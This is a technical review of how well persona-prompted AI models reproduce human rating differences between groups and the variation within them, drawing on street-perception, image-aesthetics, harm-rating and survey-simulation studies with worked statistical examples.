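A persona may improve a prediction just by stating a useful fact. For example, the letter-chart score on Chen's low-vision cards is a good estimate of the smallest print the reader can read in sentences. Chen therefore compared the personas with a rule that uses this score as the prediction. The rule was off by 0.15 on average, or one and a half lines of the chart. A model that simulates the reader should do at least as well, and when a reader's print limit differs from their score, the model's prediction should differ from the score in the same direction.

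The equivalent for cyclists would be a rule such as "if the persona is interested but concerned, answer 1 where there is no protected lane and 3 where there is one." A VLM that predicts human ratings no better than this rule provides no information beyond the definition of the type. None of the cycling results described so far includes this test.

### Measuring agreement on group gaps

None of the measures so far shows directly whether a model reproduces group gaps. For that, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad calculated the gap on each image, once from the real ratings (q) and once from the simulated ones (p). They then measured the agreement over all images and pairs of groups with an *uncentered correlation*:

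Agreement = Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²)

The formula is the same as Pearson's, except that it doesn't subtract the averages first. A model therefore gets credit for reproducing the general tendency of one group to give higher ratings than the other.

Suppose confident cyclists rate three streets higher than concerned cyclists do, by .10, .08 and .12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model predicts gaps of .05, .06 and .04:

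| | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap, q | .10 | .08 | .12 | |
| Predicted gap, p | .05 | .06 | .04 | |
| pq | .0050 | .0048 | .0048 | .0146 |
| p² | .0025 | .0036 | .0016 | .0077 |
| q² | .0100 | .0064 | .0144 | .0308 |

The uncentered correlation is .0146/√(.0077 × .0308), or about .95. For the *centered* correlation, researchers first subtract the average gap for each pair of groups. Subtracting the average real gap of .10 leaves 0, −.02 and .02, and subtracting the average predicted gap of .05 leaves 0, .01 and −.01. The correlation between these two sets of values is −1.

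The model correctly predicts that confident cyclists give higher ratings on average, but it predicts the smallest gap on the third street, where the real gap is largest. A model that predicted a gap of .05 on every street would get an even higher uncentered score, about .99, without using any information about the streets.

Neither version accounts for the size of the gaps, so doubling every predicted gap would not change the result. The *relative effect*, which Chen uses for changes such as blurring a photograph, can account for size. It divides the model's effect by the human effect, so 1 means the two are equal and 0 means the model shows none. Here it would be .05/.10, or one half. Chen counts a model's effect as equal to people's only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25, and as absent only if the interval lies between −0.20 and 0.20. An interval from −0.1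 to 0.9 would support neither conclusion, though a careless reader of a conventional significance test might report "no effect".

#### Raters whose cards the model did not see

A simulated group can also match a real one for a reason unrelated to what defines the group. If most of the art lovers who rated a painting were elderly, and their personas gave their ages, the model could match their average rating by responding to age. It would then be wrong about other art lovers.

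To test whether agreement depended on which raters were sampled, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad randomly split each group's raters of an image into halves A and B. Over 20 random splits, they compared the gaps in the model's ratings for half A's cards with the real gaps in half B. An average over half a group is noisier than one over the whole group, which lowers agreement regardless of whose cards the model was given, so they also compared half A's simulated gaps with half A's own real gaps. For nationality groups rating paintings, agreement was .092 with the same raters and .021 with the others, so most of it depended on who happened to be in the sample.

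The two halves also give a human reference score, √(Σ qA qB / Σ qB²), where qA and qB are the real gaps in each half. This is the score to expect from a perfect, noise-free prediction tested on half B. For groups with different levels of interest in art, it was .262, which makes the model's .229 look much better than it does alone. Nearly all of the model's score came from one group giving higher ratings throughout, and its centered score was .032. That score is hard to interpret because the centered gaps in the two human halves didn't agree, so the human data contained no detectable pattern across paintings for the model to reproduce.

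### Aligned, flattened, reversed or mixed

*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* compares groups by their choices between two street scenes. For each pair of scenes, the researchers used existing human data to work out which scene each group would call safer, for example, or whether it would rate them the same. They derived the model's choice for each group from its scores for the two scenes. If women would choose the left scene and men the right, the outcomes are:

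| Model's choice for women | Model's choice for men | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Aligned |
| Right | Left | Reversed |
| Left | Left | Flattened |
| Left | Same | Mixed |

A result is *aligned* only if the model's choice matches the human one for every group. It is *reversed* if every choice is the opposite of the human one ("same" counts as its own opposite), and *flattened* if the model makes one choice for all groups. All other results are *mixed*.

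"Aligned" becomes very strict as the number of groups grows. A model choosing at random among left, right and same would be aligned one time in nine with two groups, but one time in 243 with five. A model that gets four of five countries right can still only be classed as mixed or flattened. A low share of aligned results therefore doesn't show that the model was usually wrong about individual groups.

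A result can count as "flattened" even when the model's scores differ between groups. Suppose the model scores the left scene 60 and the right 50 for women, and 56 and 55 for men. The groups' scores differ in a plausible direction, but the result counts as flattened because the left scene scores higher for both. In this study, 81.7% of all results were flattened and 2.2% were aligned. The main chart leaves out the mixed results, which raises the flattened share to about 95%.

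### Why a language model's approval is not validation

Asking a language model whether answers "fit the persona" is cheaper than collecting human ratings, but it can favour a model that predicts those ratings less well. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o judge written explanations of bikeability ratings, including its own, partly on how well they matched the concerns of each type of cyclist. GPT-4o's own explanations scored .995 out of 1 on this measure, while those of the model that Dai and colleagues had trained on human ratings scored .95. But GPT-4o's ratings correlated less with real cyclists' ratings (.25) than the trained model's did (.48). GPT-4o's ratings were also off by an average of one full point on a four-step scale. Answering 2 every time would give the same average error if cyclists had used the four steps equally often.

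GPT-4o judges the explanations it writes, and it can only compare them with what it has learned about concerned cyclists. If what it has learned is wrong, it will write mistaken explanations and then approve them. A judge model from another company would remove any bias GPT-4o has towards its own writing, but that model may well have learned the same stereotype from similar text.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad found the same mismatch between comments and ratings without using a language model as judge. They trained a simple classifier to guess a persona's level of photographic experience from the words in its comments. It scored .70 on a measure where .50 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the comments did reflect the persona. But for the same collection of photographs, the simulated ratings reversed the differences between real viewers at those levels of experience. They therefore treat the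 comment test as a manipulation check, which can show that a persona affected what the model wrote, but not that real viewers of that kind would agree with it.

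## What human ratings alone show about respondent types

Even a perfect model can reproduce only the differences between respondents that their profiles predict. If concerned cyclists disagree with each other about a street nearly as much as they disagree with confident ones, then telling a model that someone is a concerned cyclist will do little to help it predict that person's ratings. Researchers can use human ratings to measure how much a profile predicts, before they run a model.

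### The parts of a rating

Suppose two confident and two concerned cyclists rate how comfortable they would feel in two places, from 1 to 7:

| | Separate path | Busy road | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (confident) | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Ben (confident) | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cem (concerned) | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Dee (concerned) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The overall average is 4. Each rating is 4 plus or minus five parts:

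- *Image* (1 point): the path averages 5 and the road 3.
- *Group* (0.5): the confident riders average 4.5 and the concerned riders 3.5.
- *Group-by-image* (0.5): the groups agree about the path, where both average 5, but are two points apart on the road. The group part alone would put them one point apart on both.
- *Person* (1): Ana and Cem rate a point above their group's average, Ben and Dee a point below.
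- *Residual* (1): whatever is left. It combines a rider's personal reaction to that image with plain noise, and the two can't be separated unless people rate the same image twice.

Ana's 7 for the path is therefore 4 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 1. Squaring each part after the 4 and averaging over the eight ratings gives variances of 1, 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5.

A simulator with complete information about the images and the two groups, but nothing else about the riders, would predict 5 for everyone on the path, and 4 or 2 on the road, depending on the group. These predictions would account for 1.5 of the total variance of 3.5, or 43%. But 1.0 of that comes from the image, which a prompt without a persona could capture. The persona can add at most 0.5, or 14% of the total variance, even though the groups' ratings differ by two points on the busy road.

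With real data, Ana and Ben may also be unusual for confident riders, and part of the group difference would then reflect the four individuals rather than their groups. A fair test of a profile is therefore whether it predicts the ratings of new people.

### Predicting new raters from their profiles

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad ran this test on two public collections of photographs, PARA and EVA, and one public collection of paintings, LAPIS. The last three rows of the table give the share of variation around the image averages that each predictor explained, compared with predicting the same value for everyone.

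| | PARA | EVA | LAPIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,000 | 4,070 | 4,000 |
| Rating scale | 1–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| Raters per image | 26 | 34 | 23 |
| Reliability of one rating | .47 | .22 | .19 |
| Reliability of the group average | .96 | .91 | .84 |
| Full profile, new raters | −1.5% | −3.4% | −0.9% |
| Best single attribute, new raters | 0.4% (age) | none | 1.8% (interest in art) |
| Rater's own ratings of other images | 18% | 31% | 19% |

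The reliability of a single rating is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the images. On LAPIS this is 19%, so even a model that predicted every painting's true average rating exactly would correlate with individual ratings at only .43 (the square root of .19). The other 81% comes from differences between viewers, their reactions to particular paintings, and noise.

To test whether profiles explain any of this, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad subtracted each image's average rating from its individual ratings. They then fitted a regression to the profiles of four-fifths of the raters and used it to predict how the other raters deviated from the averages, repeating this until every rater had been in the test group. They used the same profiles as in their persona cards, so PARA's included personality scores as well as demographics.

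In all three collections, the full profile predicted new raters' judgements slightly worse than a constant did. A regression can do worse than a constant when it overfits to the raters it was fitted on, but a version designed to limit overfitting gave the same result. Even the small positive figures for single attributes are inflated, because the researchers chose the best attribute using the same raters they tested it on.

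As the last row shows, people differed in stable ways, whether in taste or in how generously they rated, but their recorded profiles did not predict either kind of difference.

This test predicts a single number per rater, so it covers only the group and person parts of a rating. If young viewers liked street photographs more than older viewers did, and landscapes less, the two differences could cancel out and the regression would detect neither.

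The split-half comparison of centered gaps, which leave out each pair of groups' average gap, shows that age groups disagree more about some photographs than others (the group-by-image part). For age groups on EVA, a perfect prediction would have correlated at about .31 with the gaps in one half of the raters. The figures for PARA were .11 to .16, and on LAPIS the two halves didn't agree at all. Even on EVA, only about 9% of the variation in the measured gaps was repeatable, because each gap is based on a handful of raters.

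### Evidence that groups differ

#### Street scenes in five countries

The largest attempt to measure such differences for streets is the SPECS survey. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, recruited 200 people in each of Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States. The survey used 400 street photographs, 80 from one city in each country. Each participant made 50 choices between two photographs, five for each of ten questions, such as which place looked safer or better for cycling. From these choices, the researchers calculated a score from 0 to 10 for each image, separately for each group.

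Human ratings differed significantly between demographic groups in eight cases, and between people with high and low scores on a personality trait in seven. For example, men and women differed on safety when all countries were combined, and in the Netherlands people in their twenties differed from those over 50 on cycling. There were no significant demographic differences in Chile or Singapore.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Five demographic characteristics, ten questions and six sets of participants (each country, plus everyone together) allow up to 300 comparisons, of which about 15 would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. There were fewer tests than that because some groups had too few ratings to compare, but chance could plausibly have produced about as many findings as the survey did.

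Pairwise choices also can't capture some differences between groups. A woman who finds every street unsafe still has to say which of two is safer, or that they are the same, so her choices can show that she worries about different streets than a man does (the group-by-image part), but not that she is more worried overall. The main test, however, compared each group's average score over all images, where disagreements about particular streets tend to cancel out. Scores for individual images were also noisy, with some based on as few as four comparisons when an earlier study had recommended 22.

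Where people live may matter more. Participants in Santiago rated the other four cities 0.48 standard deviations more beautiful than their own. Those in the Amsterdam area rated the other cities up to 0.29 standard deviations lower than their own on several positive qualities. Participants as a whole also gave Amsterdam the highest scores, so its residents may partly share the general view. *It is not always greener on the other side* (Quintana, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on which places look greener, found that demographics and personality made no significant difference but country of residence did.

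*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* cites SPECS as evidence that people have no single standard for judging streets. That may well be true, but the survey doesn't show how much of the variation in judgements is explained by respondents' profiles, as Quintana and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Harmful generated images

The DIVE dataset has clearer effect sizes. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, analysed ratings from 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, and rated how harmful they found each image on a five-point scale. The researchers favoured images on which earlier safety raters had disagreed.

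They reported the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, where .50 means no difference:

| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | .55 | .52 |
| Black above White raters | .57 | .53 |
| Generation Z above Generation X | .503 | .502 |

All six differences were statistically significant, including the one in the last row, where the groups are practically identical. The gaps shrank when people judged how others would react, so a model that estimates how harmful people in general would find something should show smaller differences between personas than one that predicts each persona's own reaction.

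Overall agreement between raters was low, at .24, where 1 is perfect agreement. To see whether people agreed more with their own group, Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men. The highest ratio for any combination they tested was 1.39, for Black members of Generation Z. If that group's agreement with outsiders were .24, its members would agree with each other at about .33, a real difference that still leaves a great deal of disagreement within the group.

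The gaps also depended on the image. To simulate ordinary safety testing, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 as unsafe that the remaining raters would have passed. White raters tended to do the opposite, passing 17 that the others flagged.

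For a company deciding which images to block, 24 missed cases could matter much more than you would expect from a probability of .57. The exact counts are uncertain because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, and repeated draws of five mostly reuse the same answers. Six different people might flag different images.

### How a real gap can predict so little

DIVE's group differences and the failed profile regressions are compatible. If ratings follow a bell curve, a probability of .57 corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. For two groups of equal size, the share of variance that membership explains is:

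share = d² / (d² + 4)

where d is the gap divided by the standard deviation within each group. With d = 0.25, the share is 1.5%. Knowing the rater's group would barely improve a guess about that person's answer.

The same gap is easy to detect in averages, because individual differences cancel out. If 300 people from each group rated an image, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.08 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.25 would be three times its standard error. A larger survey would make the gap more certain, but group membership would still explain only 1.5% of the variance.

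Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad measured the average gaps between age groups for some of EVA's raters and images, then used them to predict the gaps among other raters on other images. The predictions correlated with the real gaps at .25, so the age differences carried over to new people. But age explained nothing about how an individual new rater differed from the other raters.

Treating a group's average as a description of its members is called the ecological fallacy. A persona prompt that gives only a demographic label and asks for one person's answer risks this mistake. The mistake is less of a problem for a planner who needs the group's average for each street, because small gaps between groups can add up to a different decision when thousands of people use the street. The profile regressions are not evidence against using personas for that purpose.

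### Ratings of text

Researchers had already found similar results for text. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used ten datasets in which people rated posts, emails or comments for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that separated the effect of the text from that of the rater's recorded characteristics. Those characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. The text and the characteristics together left between about 25% and 70% unexplained.

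These figures are somewhat more favourable than those for PARA, EVA and LAPIS, but they come from the same raters the regressions were fitted to. The regressions also don't allow for interactions between characteristics. The profiles in the video study added 2.6 percentage points, which is within the same range.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic groups help predict individual people's ratings. They trained a model on toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, with a separate component for each person, then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with the original model or the random groups. For men, the accuracy scores were 68.0 without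 groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones.

The model already had each person's earlier ratings, so it may not have needed their demographics. In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a new language model on five rating tasks with 2,614 raters and also tested it on people it had never seen. Demographics improved its predictions for people in the training data, but giving each person an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. For new people, demographics made a negligible difference. The gain for people in the training data came mainly from those with a unique combination of attributes, because their demographics identified them individually.

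Some results are positive. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model that sends each rating through different components depending on the rater's demographics. It beat the alternatives for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset, and did well on other tasks where raters disagreed a lot and demographics were predictive. It did worse on a safety task where demographics were not predictive. The model also learned about individual raters, and 40 to 92% of the test raters, depending on the dataset, had appeared in training, so these results don't show how well demographics alone would predict a new rater's judgements.

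#### Groups that react to different texts

The group-by-image part has a close equivalent in text, where the evidence is more encouraging. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language, allowing each rater and each text its own general rating level. In two of the datasets, one of offensive comments and one of hate speech, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of the offensive comments had found demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these effects may have disappeared because the new analysis allowed for individual differences between raters.

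Some features of a comment did affect some raters more than others. The number of hateful words made little difference to how offensive younger raters found a comment, but its effect increased with the rater's age. A persona prompt that simply made older raters harsher on every comment would not reproduce this pattern.

### Why attitudes and experience may predict more

Demographics usually affect a rating indirectly. An older person may be less likely to have cycled recently, and someone who hasn't cycled recently may be more afraid of traffic. Suppose age correlates with recent experience at .3, and experience correlates with the rating at .5. If age affects the rating only through experience, it correlates with the rating at .3 × .5 = .15. Experience then explains 25% of the variance in the rating, and age about 2%.

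*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people with the same basic demographics agree with each other on opinion questions at a kappa of only about .5, which leaves much for other characteristics to explain. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which concerns posts about a US election, the strongest group difference was in how readily people of different political ideologies labelled a post as speculation. The association was .27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only .06 for labelling posts as conspiracy theories.

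Attitudes and experience don't always predict ratings better than demographics do, and whether an attribute helps depends on what people are rating. Interest in art was the best single predictor on LAPIS, but on PARA age was a better predictor than experience of art or photography, and on EVA photographic skill did not predict ratings. Hu and Collier's highest figure for text, 10.6%, came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour, but another dataset with attitudes reached 4.5%, while two with only demographics reached 9 to 10%. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that demographics matter mainly for socially charged tasks such as judging toxicity.

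The best predictors also tend to be the ones most like the question itself. For comparison, Hu and Collier found that personal characteristics, including political attitudes, explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president, which they attribute partly to polarisation. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that written summaries of a person's values carry more information about their ratings than demographics do, but a language model wrote those summaries from ratings the person had already given. Cyclist types have the same advantage over age and gender when the question is about busy roads, since comfort on such roads defines the types.

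## Accuracy and lost variation in simulated text surveys

In text surveys, which researchers have simulated for longer than image ratings, the average simulated answers are often close to the human averages. But simulated respondents who share a profile mostly agree, and their answers vary much less than those of real people who fit it. If a profile predicts so little about a real person's ratings, these simulated respondents should often disagree.

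### The first silicon samples

The term "silicon sample" comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The study turned the recorded details of thousands of participants in American political surveys into short first-person "backstories" covering race, gender, age, politics and other characteristics. GPT-3 then continued each backstory, producing one simulated respondent for each real one. The people who wrote the internet text GPT-3 learned from are not a cross-section of the country, but taking the backstories from a national survey gave the simulated sample a representative mix of people.

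Argyle and colleagues used the name *algorithmic fidelity* for how accurately a model mirrors the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in different human groups. They proposed four criteria for it, without numerical thresholds:

1. Readers can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Readers can work out from an answer what kind of person the backstory described.
3. Answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
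4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

To test the first two, they had GPT-3 and real people each list four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 other people judged the lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

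A second study compared votes for president:

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, real participants | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3's vote matched the real person's | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same, strong partisans only | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same, pure independents only | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The backstories included the person's party and ideology, which make a strong partisan's vote easy to predict. GPT-3 predicted independents' votes little better than chance, though political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. In a third study, GPT-3 was given a person's answers to eleven survey questions and generated an answer to the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data, with an average difference in strength of −.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

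None of the four criteria directly requires simulated people of the same type to differ from each other as much as real ones do. The voting study couldn't have shown whether they do, because Argyle and colleagues counted any probability above .50 as a Republican vote. If every simulated member of a group had a 60% chance of voting Republican, all of them would have been counted as Republican voters.

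Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* that simulated averages were close to those of a real survey, but the answers varied too little. As Fröhling and colleagues note, the simulated data also failed to reproduce known regression coefficients, which measure how strongly an attitude depends on characteristics such as age or party. The results changed with prompt wording and model updates. These early studies used models that are now several generations old, so newer results are a better guide to what silicon samples can do.

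### What a persona adds

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persona brings a model's answers closer to those of the person it describes. The study used data from about 2,350 American participants in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. Two models answered 31 questions for each participant, once with up to eight demographic facts about the person and once without. Adding the persona changed the share of answers that exactly matched the participant's from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither difference was statistically significant.

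The changes were larger in some small groups than on average. Among people who had never had a job, for example, the persona lowered Llama's exact matches from 39.2% to 30.6%. Both models are small by current standards, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so stronger models might make better use of the same facts.

Fröhling and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with six models and four surveys from the United States and Germany. For each of 20 questions per survey, they gave the models five facts or opinions about each participant and compared the overall distributions of simulated and human answers. Personas brought the two distributions closer than persona-free prompts did. They worked better on questions that divided people than on questions where most people agreed, while persona-free prompts did better on the latter. The best personas contained the five items most closely linked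 to the question in existing survey data. Results were worse when the language model chose the items.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared each answer with one real person's. Fröhling and colleagues compared overall distributions, which can match even if the model assigns answers to the wrong people, so some of the benefit on divisive questions may come simply from making the answers vary. The studies also used different personas, and five items chosen for each question should help more than a fixed set of demographics.

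### Predicting a person's other answers

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave the model much more information about each person. They used a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The model received five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 questions, and had to predict their answers to 14 others. Ku and colleagues compared three language models with conventional statistical methods:

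| Method | Exact matches | Predicted SD ÷ human SD |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular answer every time | 46.6% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | .38 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | .67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | .85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | .84 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | .72 |

The language models were "zero-shot", meaning that their prompts contained no examples of other individuals' answers, whereas the random forest was trained on data from about 960 people. But the prompts did include how the population had answered, so choosing the most popular answer each time would have matched 46.6% of answers. With the other information about each person, the best language model improved on that by 5.5 percentage points, and the random forest by 11.7. A researcher would also need existing survey results to write this prompt.

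Accuracy varied a lot by topic. The language models averaged 67% on the question of which party would do most to improve welfare, an opinion closely tied to party loyalty. They averaged 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, while the random forest reached 56%. That question has eleven possible answers, which makes exact matches harder for both the language models and the random forest.

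The random forest's predictions also varied less than people's answers, which is normal for predictions. If most people with a certain profile answer 4, then 4 is the best guess for each of them, even though some will answer 2. The narrower spread becomes a problem when researchers treat the predictions as if they were a sample of people.

*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compares the answers of 277 professional philosophers with those of models given personas based on them, including details such as their specialisms, interests and doctoral institution. Seven models, one of them a specially trained version of another, were asked 100 philosophical questions, with answers on a scale from "reject" to "accept". The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. (Shi and Haupt give 1.8 to 3.6 on the project's website,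 using a different rule to choose which option to analyse.) The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, presumably the ones they knew or cared about, while the models answered 36 to 70%.

The models were most accurate on questions where philosophers agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, their typical error was .11 on whether other minds exist, which hardly any philosopher doubts, and .45 on arguments for the existence of God. The philosophers' own answers about those arguments had a standard deviation of about .41, so giving every philosopher the average answer would have produced a slightly smaller error than simulating each one.

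### How much variation goes missing

Current commercial models can lose far more variation than this. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions on immigration and morality as each of 2,012 real residents of Singapore, 30 times per person. The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 human SDs, but the simulated answers had only 23 to 24% of the human SD. On eight questions, the simulated answers did not vary. Asked how justifiable benefits fraud is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), real people averaged 2.51, with an SD of 2.20, while every simulated respondent answered 1. On homosexuality, a more divisive subject in Singapore, the model kept 66 to 70% of the human SD. Asking all the questions in one prompt rather than in several made little difference to the overall loss.

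These figures pool everyone in the sample. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, separated the variation between profiles from the variation among people with the same profile. They built a persona for each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey from 31 recorded attributes, including 21 personal values, such as how important it is to follow rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about matters such as trust, immigration and climate change. A regression measured how much of the variation in answers the persona could predict. In the table, the total variance of the human answers is 1:

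| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by the persona | .192 | .617 | .468 |
| Variance left over | .808 | .255 | .147 |
| Total | 1.000 | .872 | .615 |

Gemini's total variance was close to the human level (.872 of the human variance, or an SD 93% as large) because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. Its answers differed too much between profiles and too little among people whose profiles would predict the same answer. The SD remaining after accounting for profiles was only 56% of the human figure for Gemini and 43% for GPT-5-mini. Some of the remaining human variation is inconsistency, because the same person may answer differently a week later. But the gap remained even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that only half of the variance in human answers was reliable.

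The personas did give the models some information about the individuals. A model that gave the exact typical answer for every profile would produce answers that correlate with individual people's at .44. Gemini's answers correlated at .59 with these typical answers and at .28 with the individuals' answers. If Gemini's answers matched individuals' only through what is typical of their profiles, the expected correlation would be .59 × .44, or .26. This is close to .28, so Gemini's answers seem to reflect little about individuals beyond what is typical of people like them.

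Simulated answers also combine in fewer ways than real ones. Two people who distrust strangers may hold opposite views on religion or redistribution, and real surveys contain many such combinations. Suchecki and Florès found almost ten independent patterns in the human answers but only about five in each model's, by one measure.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, examined these combinations in two American surveys. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point. For each real person, they compared the distance to the nearest simulated person with the distance to the nearest other real person, focusing on the people the simulation covered worst. A score of 1 means the simulated sample is as good as a second human sample, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and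 between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey.

For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko wrote a simple program that picks each answer at random according to how popular it was within the demographic group. It ignores the simulated person's other answers, so it might describe the same person as both devout and an atheist. It still scored better than all six models, at 1.16 and 1.25, although it had the advantage of taking the popularity figures from the same human data. Correcting each model's answers to match the human distribution on every question lowered the scores to between 1.13 and 1.23, still above 1, so matching the distribution on each question is not enough to produce a realistic set of people. Generating more respondents was not enough either for three of the models, which still scored above 1 with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones.

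### Why lost variation makes groups look more distinct

Suppose two groups of people have average scores of 3.0 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, with an SD of 1 within each group. A model reproduces both averages exactly, but its simulated groups have an SD of only 0.2. (The scores could be averages over several questions, so that they can take values such as 3.4.) If the scores follow a bell curve:

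| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 3.0 and 3.4 | 3.0 and 3.4 |
| SD within each group | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Gap, in SDs | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Chance that a random member of the second group outscores one of the first | 61% | 92% |
| Share of variance explained by group | 4% | 50% |
| Respondents per group for the gap to be twice its standard error | 50 | 2 |

The gap between the groups is 0.4 points in both columns, but the real groups overlap heavily while the simulated ones barely overlap. The simulated data therefore makes group membership look like one of the most important facts about a person. A researcher who used this data to plan a human survey would recruit far too few people, because seeing the gap clearly takes dozens of real respondents but only a handful of simulated ones.

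Lam and colleagues' results suggest that an SD one-fifth the human size is realistic for the whole sample, though they did not measure SDs within groups. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the residual SD shrank less than this, but the differences between profiles also grew. As a result, the typical difference between profiles, relative to the residual SD, was about 3.2 times the human figure for Gemini and 3.7 times for GPT-5-mini. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) also found that language models understate the variation within identity groups.

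Anyone reporting a simulated group gap should therefore give it in rating-scale points as well as in SDs. Dividing the gap by the human SD, if a survey provides one, also avoids the problem.

### What causes the loss

#### Choosing the most likely answer

A model that always gives the most likely answer for a persona would make both of the errors that Suchecki and Florès found. Suppose 55% of people with one profile agree with a statement, and 45% of people with another profile do. The model would answer "agree" for everyone with the first profile and "disagree" for everyone with the second. The gap between the profiles would grow from 10 percentage points to 100, and answers within each profile would not vary at all.

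The decoding method alone can produce this result, and both Gemini and the models in the philosophy study ran at a temperature of 0. But more random decoding doesn't restore much of the variation. Lam and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and still lost three-quarters of the human SD. Kumagae and Kaneko tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and no model's score changed by more than .033. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times under each of 1,000 personas, and the variance between runs was only 12% of the leftover human variance. Most of the loss must therefore already be in the probabilities the model gives each answer.

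Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help. When Kumagae and Kaneko had two models reason more before answering, the simulated respondents clustered more tightly around typical sets of answers.

#### Preference training

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to give the kind of answer people prefer. This could teach it to settle on a single good answer, which is useful in an assistant but harmful in a simulated population. Fröhling and colleagues describe the most direct evidence, a comparison by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026). Models without the further training did better on questions that divide people, while models with it did better on questions where most people agree.

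Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer a philosopher's real position to the opposite one. The average variance of its answers fell from .042 to .028, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher. Preference training can therefore reduce variation even when the preferred answers come from people who disagree. But they used only 3,434 examples, and the model may have overfitted to them, so the result doesn't show how much variation ordinary preference training removes.

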